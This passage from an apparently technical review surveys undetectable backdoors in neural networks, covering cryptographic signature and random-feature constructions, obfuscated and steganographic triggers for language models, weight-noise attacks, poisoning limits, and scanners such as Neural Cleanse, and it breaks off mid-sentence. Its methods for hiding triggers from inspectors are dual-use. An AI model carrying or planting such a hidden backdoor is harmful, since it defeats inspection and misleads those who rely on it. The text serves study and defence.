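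Further training doesn't reliably remove this backdoor. Ordinary inputs contain no valid signatures, so the checking part produces the same negative result on all of them, and in most natural versions this gives training no signal to adjust it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect any network from gradient descent, the standard training method, by running three copies and taking a majority vote. A slight change to one weight affects only one copy and can't alter the vote, so gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. That protection would be rather conspicuous, though, because an owner who tried to retrain the model would find that its weights stayed the same.

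### Rigged random features

The 2022 paper's other constructions hide the backdoor from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. They apply to networks in which the first layer is random and stays fixed, and training adjusts only the second. The main one uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007 with the formula

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right).$$

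Each $g_i$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each number in the input $x$. $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ means multiplying the matching entries of $g_i$ and $x$ and adding the results. Each $b_i$ is a random offset. Training determines the weights $w_i$.

The attacker first picks a secret vector $s$, which serves as the key, then draws the $g_i$ so that every $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is extremely close to a whole number plus a half. If $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is 3.5 for one feature, adding $s$ to the input shifts the angle inside that cosine by $7\pi$, or three and a half turns, and $\cos(\theta+7\pi)=-\cos\theta$. The other features change sign too, so the whole sum changes sign and the classification flips, provided that the sum wasn't almost zero to begin with. This works for any weights $w_i$, so the attacker can leave their training alone.

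The rigged $g_i$ look like ordinary normal random numbers in every direction except that of $s$, where they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers. This gave the distribution its nickname, "Gaussian pancakes". Telling it from a normal distribution without knowing $s$ is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier work showed that an efficient solution to this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that finding these vectors is hard even for quantum computers, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on that difficulty.

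The proof of undetectability shows that an efficient detector could be used to solve the lattice problem. Given a batch of vectors that might be normal or might be pancakes, someone could use the batch as the first layer, train the second layer honestly and run the detector on the resulting network. Its output would show which kind of vectors they had, which is enough to solve the problem. A tester with unlimited time could try one direction after another until the pancakes' layers showed up, so this backdoor is computationally but not statistically undetectable.

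A variant uses ReLU features, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and classifies an input by whether the features' average exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the random weights with slightly more spread along one secret direction that involves only a few of the input's numbers. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the features vary more, which raises their average above the threshold. Finding such a direction is the sparse PCA problem, which is hard if the planted clique conjecture holds. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can find a fairly small group of mutual friends hidden in a large network of random friendships. This backdoor can only change a classification from negative to positive. Anyone could also raise the average in so simple a network by scaling up the whole input, because doubling every number in it doubles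 every feature, but the backdoor does so by changing only a few numbers.

Both variants are white-box undetectable, but neither is non-replicable. Adding a fixed vector to an input activates the backdoor, so anyone who sees an input before and after this change can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

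Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with ordinary numerical software. They ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no detectable difference from clean models. Their work makes the threat more concrete by showing that an attacker doesn't need specialised cryptographic tools. The test results add little to the evidence for undetectability, because standard tests would be expected to fail whether or not a better test exists. Whether one exists depends on the hardness of the lattice problem, which they did not examine.

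Hardness assumptions can turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. If the scheme behind a signature backdoor were weakened in this way, an attacker could switch to another, because the backdoor works with essentially any secure scheme. The random-feature backdoors don't allow such a switch because each relies on the hardness of one particular problem.

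The white-box proofs also apply only to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out. The weights of a fully trained network don't follow such a distribution.

### Four claimed differences from natural adversarial examples

Goldwasser and colleagues call their backdoors "qualitatively different" from adversarial examples that arise naturally, and give four reasons.

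One difference is that a backdoor can exist where natural adversarial examples don't. Suppose that Train always returned a perfectly robust classifier. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for it could return a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from the robust one, even though every input has an adversarial example nearby. No efficient test could then certify that a classifier is robust. The argument is valid, but it assumes a training method far better than the ones in the proofs. The paper acknowledges that random-feature networks have natural adversarial examples. Even if such a method existed, an inspector couldn't use the difference, because no efficient test can find an undetectable backdoor, by definition.

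They also point to secrecy, since a planted trigger needs a key. This is proved for the signature backdoor, but for the random-feature backdoors it holds only until someone sees a triggered input. The claim also covers only one particular trigger, and the 2022 proofs don't rule out that a person without the key could find other inputs that fool the model just as well.

Another of their reasons is that a backdoor planted through the random numbers survives an audit of the algorithm and the data. But natural adversarial examples survive such an audit too, so this explains how a backdoor gets in, but not how to recognise it. As a precaution, the client can supply the random numbers, or several parties can generate them together, in which case one honest party is enough. This works if the client is only renting computing power, but not if the supplier also provides the expertise and designs the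 training.

The remaining reason is that planted changes have a size of about $d^{\varepsilon}$, while natural ones have a size of about $\sqrt d$. It is the only one of the four reasons that an inspector could hope to measure. If the attacker chooses $\varepsilon=1/4$ and the input has $d=10{,}000$ numbers, the planted change has size 10 and the natural one has size 100, ignoring constants.

The first figure is the size of a change that the attacker has built into the network. The second is an upper limit on the distance to a natural adversarial example. It comes from a geometric theorem that a random point in $d$ dimensions is very likely to lie within a distance of order $\sqrt d$ from the boundary of any nontrivial classifier. Natural adversarial examples may be much closer, and in the cosine network they apparently are, according to later work on the value of a key.

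### Collisions that clean networks also contain

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, constructed a backdoor that resists even tests with unlimited computing time. It also works in deep networks, with three restrictions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of normal random numbers that training never changes. The matrix compresses $n$ numbers into a much smaller $m$.
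- The remaining layers can't stretch or shrink distances too much. The distortion $\beta$ is the ratio between the most and the least that they can stretch a distance.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital picture.

The restriction on distances is the most demanding. It rules out ordinary ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into zero and so erases the differences between them. Bogdanov and colleagues instead use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope. Later layers also cannot compress their input, so a standard classifier that ends in ten class scores would probably not qualify.

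This backdoor lets an attacker change an input while leaving the output almost exactly as it was, which researchers call an invariance-based adversarial example. The 2022 backdoors instead use a small change to the input to produce a large change in the output.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a random vector $z$ whose $n$ entries are all +1 or −1, then draws the rows of the matrix $A$ from the normal distribution, on the condition that each row's product with $z$ is almost zero. Since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$, adding $z$ to any input barely changes the first layer's output. With $n=1000$ and $m=50$, each entry of $Az$ would normally have a magnitude of about 32, but in the backdoored matrix it is about 0.00003, ignoring constants.

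How harmful this is depends on the data. In a photograph with 256 levels of brightness, adding $z$ changes each pixel by one level, which nobody would see. A good model ought to give nearly the same output for both versions. The researchers scaled $z$ up in their demonstration to make the change visible. If the inputs were counts in a table, changing every entry by one would produce a different record.

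Having a vector like $z$ doesn't make the backdoored matrix unusual, because a clean matrix has such vectors too. Each candidate has only a minute chance of making all 50 entries of $Az$ so small, but there are $2^{1000}$ candidates, which roughly offsets those odds. If the permitted size is three times $2^{-n/m}$ (relative to the normal size of an entry), a clean matrix should have about $10^{19}$ such vectors.

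It isn't quite a typical matrix either. Choosing $z$ first and then a matrix to suit it is like choosing a child at random and then visiting the family. Large families come up too often, and so do matrices with many suitable vectors. The bias would vanish if every matrix had the same number of them. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies so little that the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is only about

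$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. This distance is the largest advantage that any test can have. For $n=1000$ and $m=50$ it is about 0.22, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They also give a quick test that comes close to this limit as the network grows. Forcing each row to be almost zero in one direction makes the weights slightly smaller overall. The squares of the 50,000 weights in the example should add up to about 50,000 in a clean matrix and 49,950 in a backdoored one, but the total varies by about 316 from one matrix to the next. An inspector who flags every total below 49,975 would catch about 53% of backdoored matrices and flag 47% of clean ones. If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, a flag raises the probability that a model is backdoored from 1% to about 1.13%.

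"Statistically undetectable" is stronger than the 2022 guarantee because it covers tests that run for any length of time, but weaker because a test's advantage only has to approach zero as the network grows and doesn't become negligible in the strict sense. Halving the limit on that advantage takes four times as much compression.

### What the key is worth

If clean networks are full of collisions, the attacker's only privilege is knowing one. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this privilege as the **backdoor strength**:

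$$\text{strength}=\frac{\text{smallest output gap that an efficient searcher without } z \text{ can achieve}}{\text{largest output gap between } x \text{ and } x+z}.$$

A strength above 1 means that the attacker can produce closer collisions than anyone else. If the usual lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta}.$$

With $n=1000$, $m=50$ and a distortion of 1, this is $2^{20}/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 4,700, ignoring constants and logarithms. The measure makes sense only for searchers with limited computing time. With unlimited time, a searcher could try every vector and find one as good as $z$, so the strength could never exceed 1.

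This margin shrinks quickly with depth. In the full theorem, each layer multiplies the guaranteed strength by the slope of the leaky ReLU, which is commonly 0.01. Two layers would reduce 4,700 to 0.47, making the guarantee worthless. More compression would restore it, and with $m=40$ instead of 50, the strength after two layers would be about 17.

The experiments don't really test the theorem. In one, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network whose first layer compressed 784 numbers into 256, using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, so the restrictions allow useful learning. But at this modest compression, the formulas above give a distance of 0.57 and a strength of 0.02. The researchers present the network as a proof of concept and leave calculating its actual distance to future work.

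In another experiment, three search algorithms looked for collisions in a single layer with $n=100$ and $m=10$. The length of $Az$ was $1.6\times10^{-10}$ for the planted vector and 0.03 for the best one the algorithms found. The planted collision was also far closer than any that a clean matrix of this size is likely to contain, so a search with unlimited computing power could tell planted and clean matrices apart. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could, but they haven't proved it. A proof would give a computational guarantee like those of 2022.

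They also report that the backdoor in the 2022 cosine network has a strength below one, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently do better than someone using it. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and don't show the calculation. Their formal definition of strength covers only collisions, whereas the cosine backdoor makes outputs differ, so they must be using an analogous measure, presumably the size of the change needed to flip the classification.

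The formula for the cosine network suggests how this could happen. Changing a single number in the input by 1 shifts the angle in each cosine by a different random amount, typically a large part of a turn or more, so all the features change unpredictably. Unless the new input lies near a training example, the sum is then roughly as likely to be positive as negative, and trying this with a few different numbers should flip its sign. By comparison, in the example with 10,000 numbers, the key changes ten of them by about 2 each.

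This is consistent with the comparison of $d^{\varepsilon}$ with $\sqrt d$, since $\sqrt d$ was only an upper limit, but it means the comparison doesn't show that planted changes are smaller than natural ones in the same network. The key's advantage there is convenience, because one fixed change works on practically every input without trial and error.

Planting the signature backdoor therefore adds a new kind of behaviour to a model, while planting the 2026 one does not. A clean model doesn't respond to signatures, so the backdoored model behaves differently on some inputs, even if nobody without the key can find them. With the compressed layer, clean models also have the kind of behaviour that was planted, so an inspector who somehow found a vector like $z$ couldn't tell from it whether anyone had tampered with the model.

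Since nobody can efficiently find such a vector in a finished model, possessing one is good evidence that a person helped make the model. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that honest developers could use this to prove that a model is theirs. A checker would only need to run the model twice, on an input of all zeros and on $z$, and check that the outputs nearly match.

### Remedies that need no detection

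If a bank can't tell whether its model has a backdoor, it can still try to use the model in a way that makes one harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper proposes random smoothing: add random noise to the input many times, run the model on each noisy copy and average the answers. Two inputs that are close together have mostly the same noisy copies, so their averages must be similar, however maliciously someone designed the model. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1 and noise of size $\sigma$, the averages at $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most

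$$\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Smoothing can reduce accuracy because it also blurs real differences between inputs. It can add an error of up to $2L\sigma\sqrt d$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with the input. With $d=10{,}000$, $L=0.001$ and $\sigma=1$, the added error is at most 0.2, but the output is guaranteed to stay within 0.25 only for changes of length up to 0.065. Extending this guarantee to the cosine key in the earlier example, which has a length of about 6.3, would take a $\sigma$ of about 97. The bound on the added error would then be 19, which is too large to be informative for outputs between −1 and 1. These are worst-case figures, and the 2022 paper cites experiments in which smoothing did little harm to several ordinary networks. A user can also measure the loss of accuracy directly.

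An attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. The signature backdoor can also use an error-correcting code, which lets the signature survive some noise.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues identify a more basic weakness of smoothing. They imagine a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The supplier might sell tax evaders a tiny change to their address that gets any return cleared, and smoothing could help against that. But the supplier might instead build in a secret blacklist of people whose returns the model always flags. This backdoor needs no change to the input, and the supplier can also corrupt the answers for all similar inputs, so averaging over them returns the corrupted answer. The corrupted region can be so small that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

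Their own method extends the trick with the faulty adding program. It queries the model only at random points away from the suspicious input. Each point looks like ordinary data, so a generally accurate model is probably right there. If the correct answers follow a linear formula, for example, the answers at two such points determine the answer at every other point on the line through them. The method requires only black-box access to the model and a level of accuracy that the user can check.

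By the paper's definition, the method succeeds if the cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, even if some of them are wrong. When the correct answers are roughly a linear or polynomial function of the input, the method cleans one answer at a time. For another class of functions, which includes yes-or-no rules that depend on only a few inputs and shallow decision trees, it can produce an entire clean model.

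Nobody has such a formula for whether a photograph shows a stop sign, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models. Even where the approach works, the tax authority would never find out whether the supplier had cheated, because the procedure and its result are the same whether or not it had.

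## From simple networks to trained image and language models

The white-box proofs of 2022 don't apply to ordinary image classifiers and language models, because nobody can write down the distribution of fully trained weights. Extending the proofs requires a reference distribution from somewhere else. Some researchers have changed what an honest supplier does, others have added a known kind of noise to a trained model, and one group has left the last step as a conjecture.

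### Scrambling every model

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) assume that honest suppliers obfuscate their models before releasing them, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. The supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The method requires indistinguishability obfuscation, the kind that Christiano and colleagues used.

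A malicious supplier adds a hidden branch to the circuit before obfuscating it. The branch reads the least significant bits of the input, such as the last digits of a salary, and sets the output if those bits meet two conditions. Some of the bits, when fed into a pseudorandom generator, must produce a number stored in the circuit. The others must be a valid signature of the rest of the input. Because of the signature, someone who sees a triggered input can't make a new one.

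The stored number hides the backdoor. The generator stretches a short secret into a number twice as long, say from 128 bits to 256. If the supplier had stored a truly random 256-bit number instead, almost certainly no input would meet the first condition, because the generator can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible numbers. The branch would then never act, so the circuit would behave exactly like a clean one, and obfuscation would hide the unused branch. No efficient test can tell the generator's numbers from random ones, so none can tell the backdoored circuit from the clean one.

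Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the stored number couldn't be replaced with a hard logic puzzle that is solvable only in the backdoored model. No known program solves all such puzzles quickly, but for any particular puzzle there is a quick program that already contains the solution, and it would detect the backdoor. Random numbers avoid this problem because every efficient test fails on nearly all of them.

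The resulting backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether this combination was possible for natural training procedures, and it's doubtful that the procedure used here counts as natural. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, and that the obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. The proof also covers only comparisons between scrambled models, so it doesn't apply if the customer insists on getting the network as it came out of training.

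The same method extends to language models. Text has no least significant bits, so the attacker uses steganography to hide the secret in the wording of the prompt. When the branch activates, a second, malicious model built into the circuit produces the answer. Kalavasis and colleagues describe all of these constructions as purely theoretical.

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) pursued a different property by compiling cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network most language models use. No efficient search can find an input that triggers the resulting backdoor, even with full access to the weights. But the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, so an inspector might still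 notice the added circuitry, as with the signature backdoor of 2022. An inspector who only searched for triggers would find at most the ordinary weaknesses that clean models also have, and could wrongly conclude that the model had no backdoor.

### A signal under noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* presents an attack named Sparse Backdoor, which works on image classifiers that somebody has already trained. Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of $d$ numbers, and one or more final layers, which turn the list into a score for each class. The attack changes only the final layers. Each column of weights $w$ in these layers controls one neuron, and the attacker replaces some or all of the columns with

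$$w+\eta+\xi s.$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\tau$ in every entry. The secret direction $s$ has length 1 and only about $\sqrt d$ nonzero entries, and $\xi$ is a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker computes a faint pattern that moves the encoder's output along $s$ when added to a picture. The encoder's output for an ordinary picture should have only a small component along $s$, so the extra term has little effect on it. When the pattern is present, the target class gains the most because the attacker gives it the largest $\xi$.

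The attack would work without the noise, which is there to create a reference distribution. The clean models in the proof are copies of the trained classifier with noise but no signal, so their columns are $w+\eta$. An inspector who knows $w$ can subtract it and divide by $\tau$. The result is a batch of vectors that are either pure noise or noise with extra variance $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$ along an unknown sparse direction. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, on which Goldwasser and colleagues based their ReLU backdoor. The reduction is much the same as theirs, but it adds the unknown vectors to the weights of a trained classifier instead of using them as a layer by themselves.

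The researchers tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), the larger ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design to images. They tested each on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs), and ran each of the nine combinations ten times. The table gives average percentages.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success, original | Trigger success, backdoored |
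|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 18.6 | 99.6 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 28.6 | 75.5 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 |
| House numbers | Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 11.6 | 75.0 |
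| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 |

The attack succeeded over 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but was less reliable on traffic signs, where results varied widely between runs. It lowered the Vision Transformer's accuracy by at most 1.4 points and that of the other two networks by about 6 to 9. Noise alone reduced accuracy by at most 0.24 points.

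Three existing detectors were then run on the backdoored models and the noised copies. Their average advantages were 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. The overall mean was 0.12. These averages ignore whether a detector flagged more backdoored models or more clean ones. For example, on house numbers with the ConvNet, Neural Cleanse flagged 10% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones, which counts as an advantage of 0.20. If differences in the wrong direction count as negative, the overall mean falls to about 0.05.

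With only ten models on each side, chance alone produces sizeable differences. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would show an average advantage of about 0.16. UNICORN reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations, which may be a real effect or luck. FeatureRE flagged either every model or none in eight of the nine. These results show that three existing detectors do badly against this attack, but they are little evidence of whether a better detector could exist, which is the question the proof addresses.

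### Where the tested models leave the proof

The hardness assumption applies only when the signal is weak enough. For $t$ altered columns and a direction with $k$ nonzero entries, $\theta$ has to be small compared with

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}.$$

For ResNet-18 with ten altered columns, $d$ is 512 and $k$ is 22, so the limit is about 17. The paper's appendix shows that $\theta$ was at least 419 times $k$ in the experiments with this network, or at least 9,200, which is over 500 times the limit. The researchers respond that the condition concerns what happens as networks grow, and that the ratio of $\theta$ to $k$ didn't rise systematically with $d$ across their three networks.

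The proof still doesn't cover the tested models, although the point about the trend is reasonable. In units of $\tau^2$, the noise gives each ResNet-18 column an average squared length of 512, while the signal adds at least 9,200. The theorem is supposed to hold even against an inspector who has the original weights. Here, that inspector could subtract them and detect the signal by measuring the length of what remains.

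Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so a backdoor that no efficient test could detect would have to leave accuracy nearly unchanged. On CIFAR-10, however, the backdoored models averaged 78.3% accuracy (standard deviation 4.3), compared with 86.8% (standard deviation 0.6) for the noised copies of ResNet-18. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, flagging every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and fewer than 1% of the noised copies. This check does far better than any of the three detectors, but the inspector has to know what a clean model of this kind should score.

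An attacker could probably repair much of this damage before delivery. Training the final layers of the backdoored ConvNet further on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass. The trigger still worked over 99% of the time after 20 passes. But further training changes the weights, so the repaired model would no longer follow the distribution in the proof.

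### Which clean models count

Eggen and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would remain even if the signal were weak enough. The proof compares backdoored models with clean models that are noised copies of a trained classifier, but honest training doesn't produce such copies. The proof therefore doesn't show that a backdoored model resembles anything an honest supplier would deliver.

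*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* addresses this objection with a principle it calls functional cleanliness, under which whether a classifier is clean depends only on how it labels inputs. A sound detector must therefore give the same result for any two classifiers that label every input identically. The noised copy labels inputs as the clean original does, so a sound detector must pass it. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient detector can pass the copy and also reliably flag the backdoored model. This holds whether or not honest training ever produces noised copies.

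The argument applies to detectors that are sound in this sense, but an inspector can still use one that isn't. For example, a test could flag any classifier with traces of added noise in its final layer. It would wrongly flag the noised copies, but honest suppliers would rarely send these, so it would raise few false alarms in practice. The proof doesn't rule out such a test, because both kinds of model in the proof contain the noise.

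Nobody has shown whether the noise is recognisable in trained weights. The three detectors examined only noised and backdoored models. The researchers infer that a detector would have nearly the same advantage if the clean models were the originals instead of the noised copies, because the two behave almost identically. That inference holds for a test of behaviour, but a test that examines the weights could still separate two models that behave identically.

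The noised copies also don't behave quite identically to the originals. The proof covers only inputs that the original classifies with a large enough margin, and the copies agreed with the originals on 97.2% to 99.97% of test pictures.

The definition of "clean" also requires that a classifier have no trigger *planted by an attacker*, which depends partly on the classifier's history, although the paper describes the condition as purely behavioural. In the house-number experiment, the trigger computed for the backdoored ConvNet already worked on 28.6% of pictures in the original ConvNet. A rule based only on behaviour couldn't distinguish a natural response like this from an equally strong planted one.

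### Directions that training has already made

Eggen and colleagues build their own attack using responses that honest training produces. To tell deer from horses, a classifier must turn their pictures into internal activations on different sides of a boundary. The researchers fit a simple linear classifier to activations from the two classes to find the direction perpendicular to this boundary, which leads from deer to horse. Every trained classifier contains directions like this, so they conclude that backdoor channels "need not be planted, only identified".

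In the attack, the researchers alter one layer's weights after training to increase their variance along the chosen direction by $\theta$. They then merge that layer into the output layer so the architecture looks ordinary. Finally, they compute a faint pattern that pushes pictures of one class along that direction towards the other class.

They tested ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and on three sets of medical images, showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue, with two pairs of classes for each network and dataset. Over the 16 cases, the pattern succeeded on average 93% of the time in the altered networks and 53% in the unaltered ones. It made one Vision Transformer classify cars as trucks 91% of the time without the alteration and 95% with it. It made another classify basophils as eosinophils (both white blood cells) 0% of the time without the alteration and 89% with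 it. The alteration lowered accuracy by at most 3 points in the Vision Transformers and by up to 9 in ResNet-18.

The attack succeeded much more often when the researchers amplified the direction further. For the same pair of blood cells in ResNet-18, the success rate was 24% with $\theta$ at 0.01, 88% at 0.025 and 97% at 0.1, and accuracy was 98.2% at all three settings. With $\theta$ at 1, the attack always succeeded, but accuracy fell to 80.7%.

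These results only partly support the claim that channels need only be identified. The directions exist in clean networks, but in many of the tests a network responded reliably only after someone had changed its weights. The comparison is also biased against the claim, because the researchers computed each pattern on the altered network, then tried it on the clean one. An attacker who had merely identified a direction would compute the pattern on the clean network and might do much better. Tao and colleagues' natural patch shows how well such a pattern can work.

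If a pattern computed this way works well enough, the attacker has found a natural backdoor. Inspection could not then reveal tampering, because the weights would be exactly what honest training had produced. If the attacker has to amplify the direction, the weights change, and an inspector might be able to detect the change.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that for some settings no practical test would have a useful chance of detecting the amplification. They leave open which settings those are. The 2022 proof doesn't carry over because it needs a random secret direction, and the direction here comes from the boundary between two classes. They concede that an inspector could estimate this direction and might also know $\theta$.

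Eggen and colleagues argue that the inspector still wouldn't know how much variance is normal. In a matrix of purely random weights, theory predicts a range for the variance along any direction, so a value above that range would be suspicious. But training also raises the variance along some directions above the range as the network learns useful features, and a planted direction may look no different. The argument depends on the inspector having no clean models for comparison, which Eggen and colleagues assume because customers who pay for training often lack the data, expertise or computing power to do it themselves. The conjecture doesn't cover a regulator who could train a few dozen clean networks for the same task.

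Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class in any of the 16 cases. Another method, SmoothInv, reconstructs a trigger for each class from noisy copies of a picture. It often found effective triggers both for the real target and for classes that nobody had attacked, as one would expect if clean networks contain many usable directions. Eggen and colleagues don't report how often Neural Cleanse raises an alarm on their clean networks, so its distinguishing advantage can't be calculated from their tests.

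### An attacker who controls only the labels

All of these constructions require an attacker who can write the weights or the circuit directly. Poisoning gives an attacker less control. Kaneko uses a short lemma to prove that poisoning can't protect a trigger rule from reconstruction.

In Kaneko's setup, a secret rule $V$ marks each input as a trigger ($V(x)=1$) or an ordinary input ($V(x)=0$). The attacker draws inputs at random, pairs triggers with the payload and ordinary inputs with normal answers, and trains a model on these pairs. The rule affects training only through these labels. Suppose the trained model fails to produce the payload on a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and wrongly produces it on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of ordinary inputs.

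Now suppose that a defender has a sample of the same size, with each input correctly marked as a trigger or not. The defender can run the attacker's own training procedure on it. To classify a new input, the defender gives it to the resulting model and checks whether the payload appears. Writing $h(x)$ for the answer, the lemma states that

$$\Pr[h(x)\neq V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

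If the attacker's model misses 10% of triggers and misfires on 4% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the defender's copy is wrong at most 7% of the time. So if an attacker can install a rule by poisoning the labels, a defender can learn it from the same number of examples. This means that poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient program can learn from examples. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it affects the weights only through the labels. This argument doesn't cover an attacker who also designs the training inputs around the secret or rigs the random numbers.

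The defender needs correctly labelled triggers, and this is a strong assumption. Kaneko suggests that they could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident, but accepts that full access to the weights doesn't by itself provide them. A defender who knows the payload can label any input by running the suspect model and checking whether the payload appears, but producing inputs that contain the trigger is difficult.

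The result covers only reconstruction, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger, and removing the behaviour. A defender with labelled triggers already knows that the model misbehaves on certain inputs, and learning a rule for the triggers wouldn't show whether someone had planted the behaviour.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the payload was a fixed sentence. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of all 16 numbers, using secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and the defender trained on the same number of examples, and the defender's model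 learned to answer yes or no instead of producing the payload.

With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sides were within two points of chance (50%). The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples (82% to 87% accuracy) but couldn't apply the rule to new lists. Both rules depended on a secret, so secrecy alone didn't stop the defenders from reconstructing the easy one. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is too small for real cryptography, so the experiment mainly shows that ordinary training fails to learn it.

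Kaneko also repeated three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' models reached 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy respectively, and the defenders' models reached 84%, 80% and 88%. Researchers had designed these triggers to escape particular detectors, but the design gave no protection against a defender with labelled examples.

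Another experiment tested a defender who is not given a set of triggers. The rule required $k$ particular strings to all appear in the text, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Given correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker for every $k$. Kaneko then replaced the correctly labelled examples with texts found by Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method that searches for text likely to make the backdoored model produce the payload. Kaneko ran the model on each text and labelled it by whether the payload appeared.

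The defender needed no more examples than before for one or two strings, and roughly three times as many for three to eight. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. The defender also knew that the model had a backdoor and knew the exact sentence it would produce, which a real inspector may not know.

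## Scanner tests on clean and poisoned classifiers

Scanners are programs that check whether a model has a backdoor. Researchers have run them on thousands of classifiers they knew to be either clean or poisoned, so they can count both false alarms and misses.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described a scanner for image classifiers that many later ones build on. It needs white-box access and a set of correctly labelled pictures. The scanner relies on how much pictures must be changed to make a classifier assign them all to one particular class. A clean classifier normally requires a large change, but if the class is the target of a backdoor, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

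The scanner looks for a shortcut as follows.

1. Choose a class $t$ and search for the smallest pattern that sends pictures of all other classes to it. The pattern consists of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose value at each pixel runs from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it). The altered picture is $x'=(1-m)x+m\Delta$, and the search minimises
$$\text{loss}(t, x')+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$
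The loss is low when the network assigns $x'$ to class $t$, and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The scanner adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on over 99% of pictures.
2. Do the same for every other class.
3. Flag any class whose pattern is abnormally small.

To decide what is abnormal, the scanner takes the median size of the patterns and the median distance of the sizes from it (MAD), and computes

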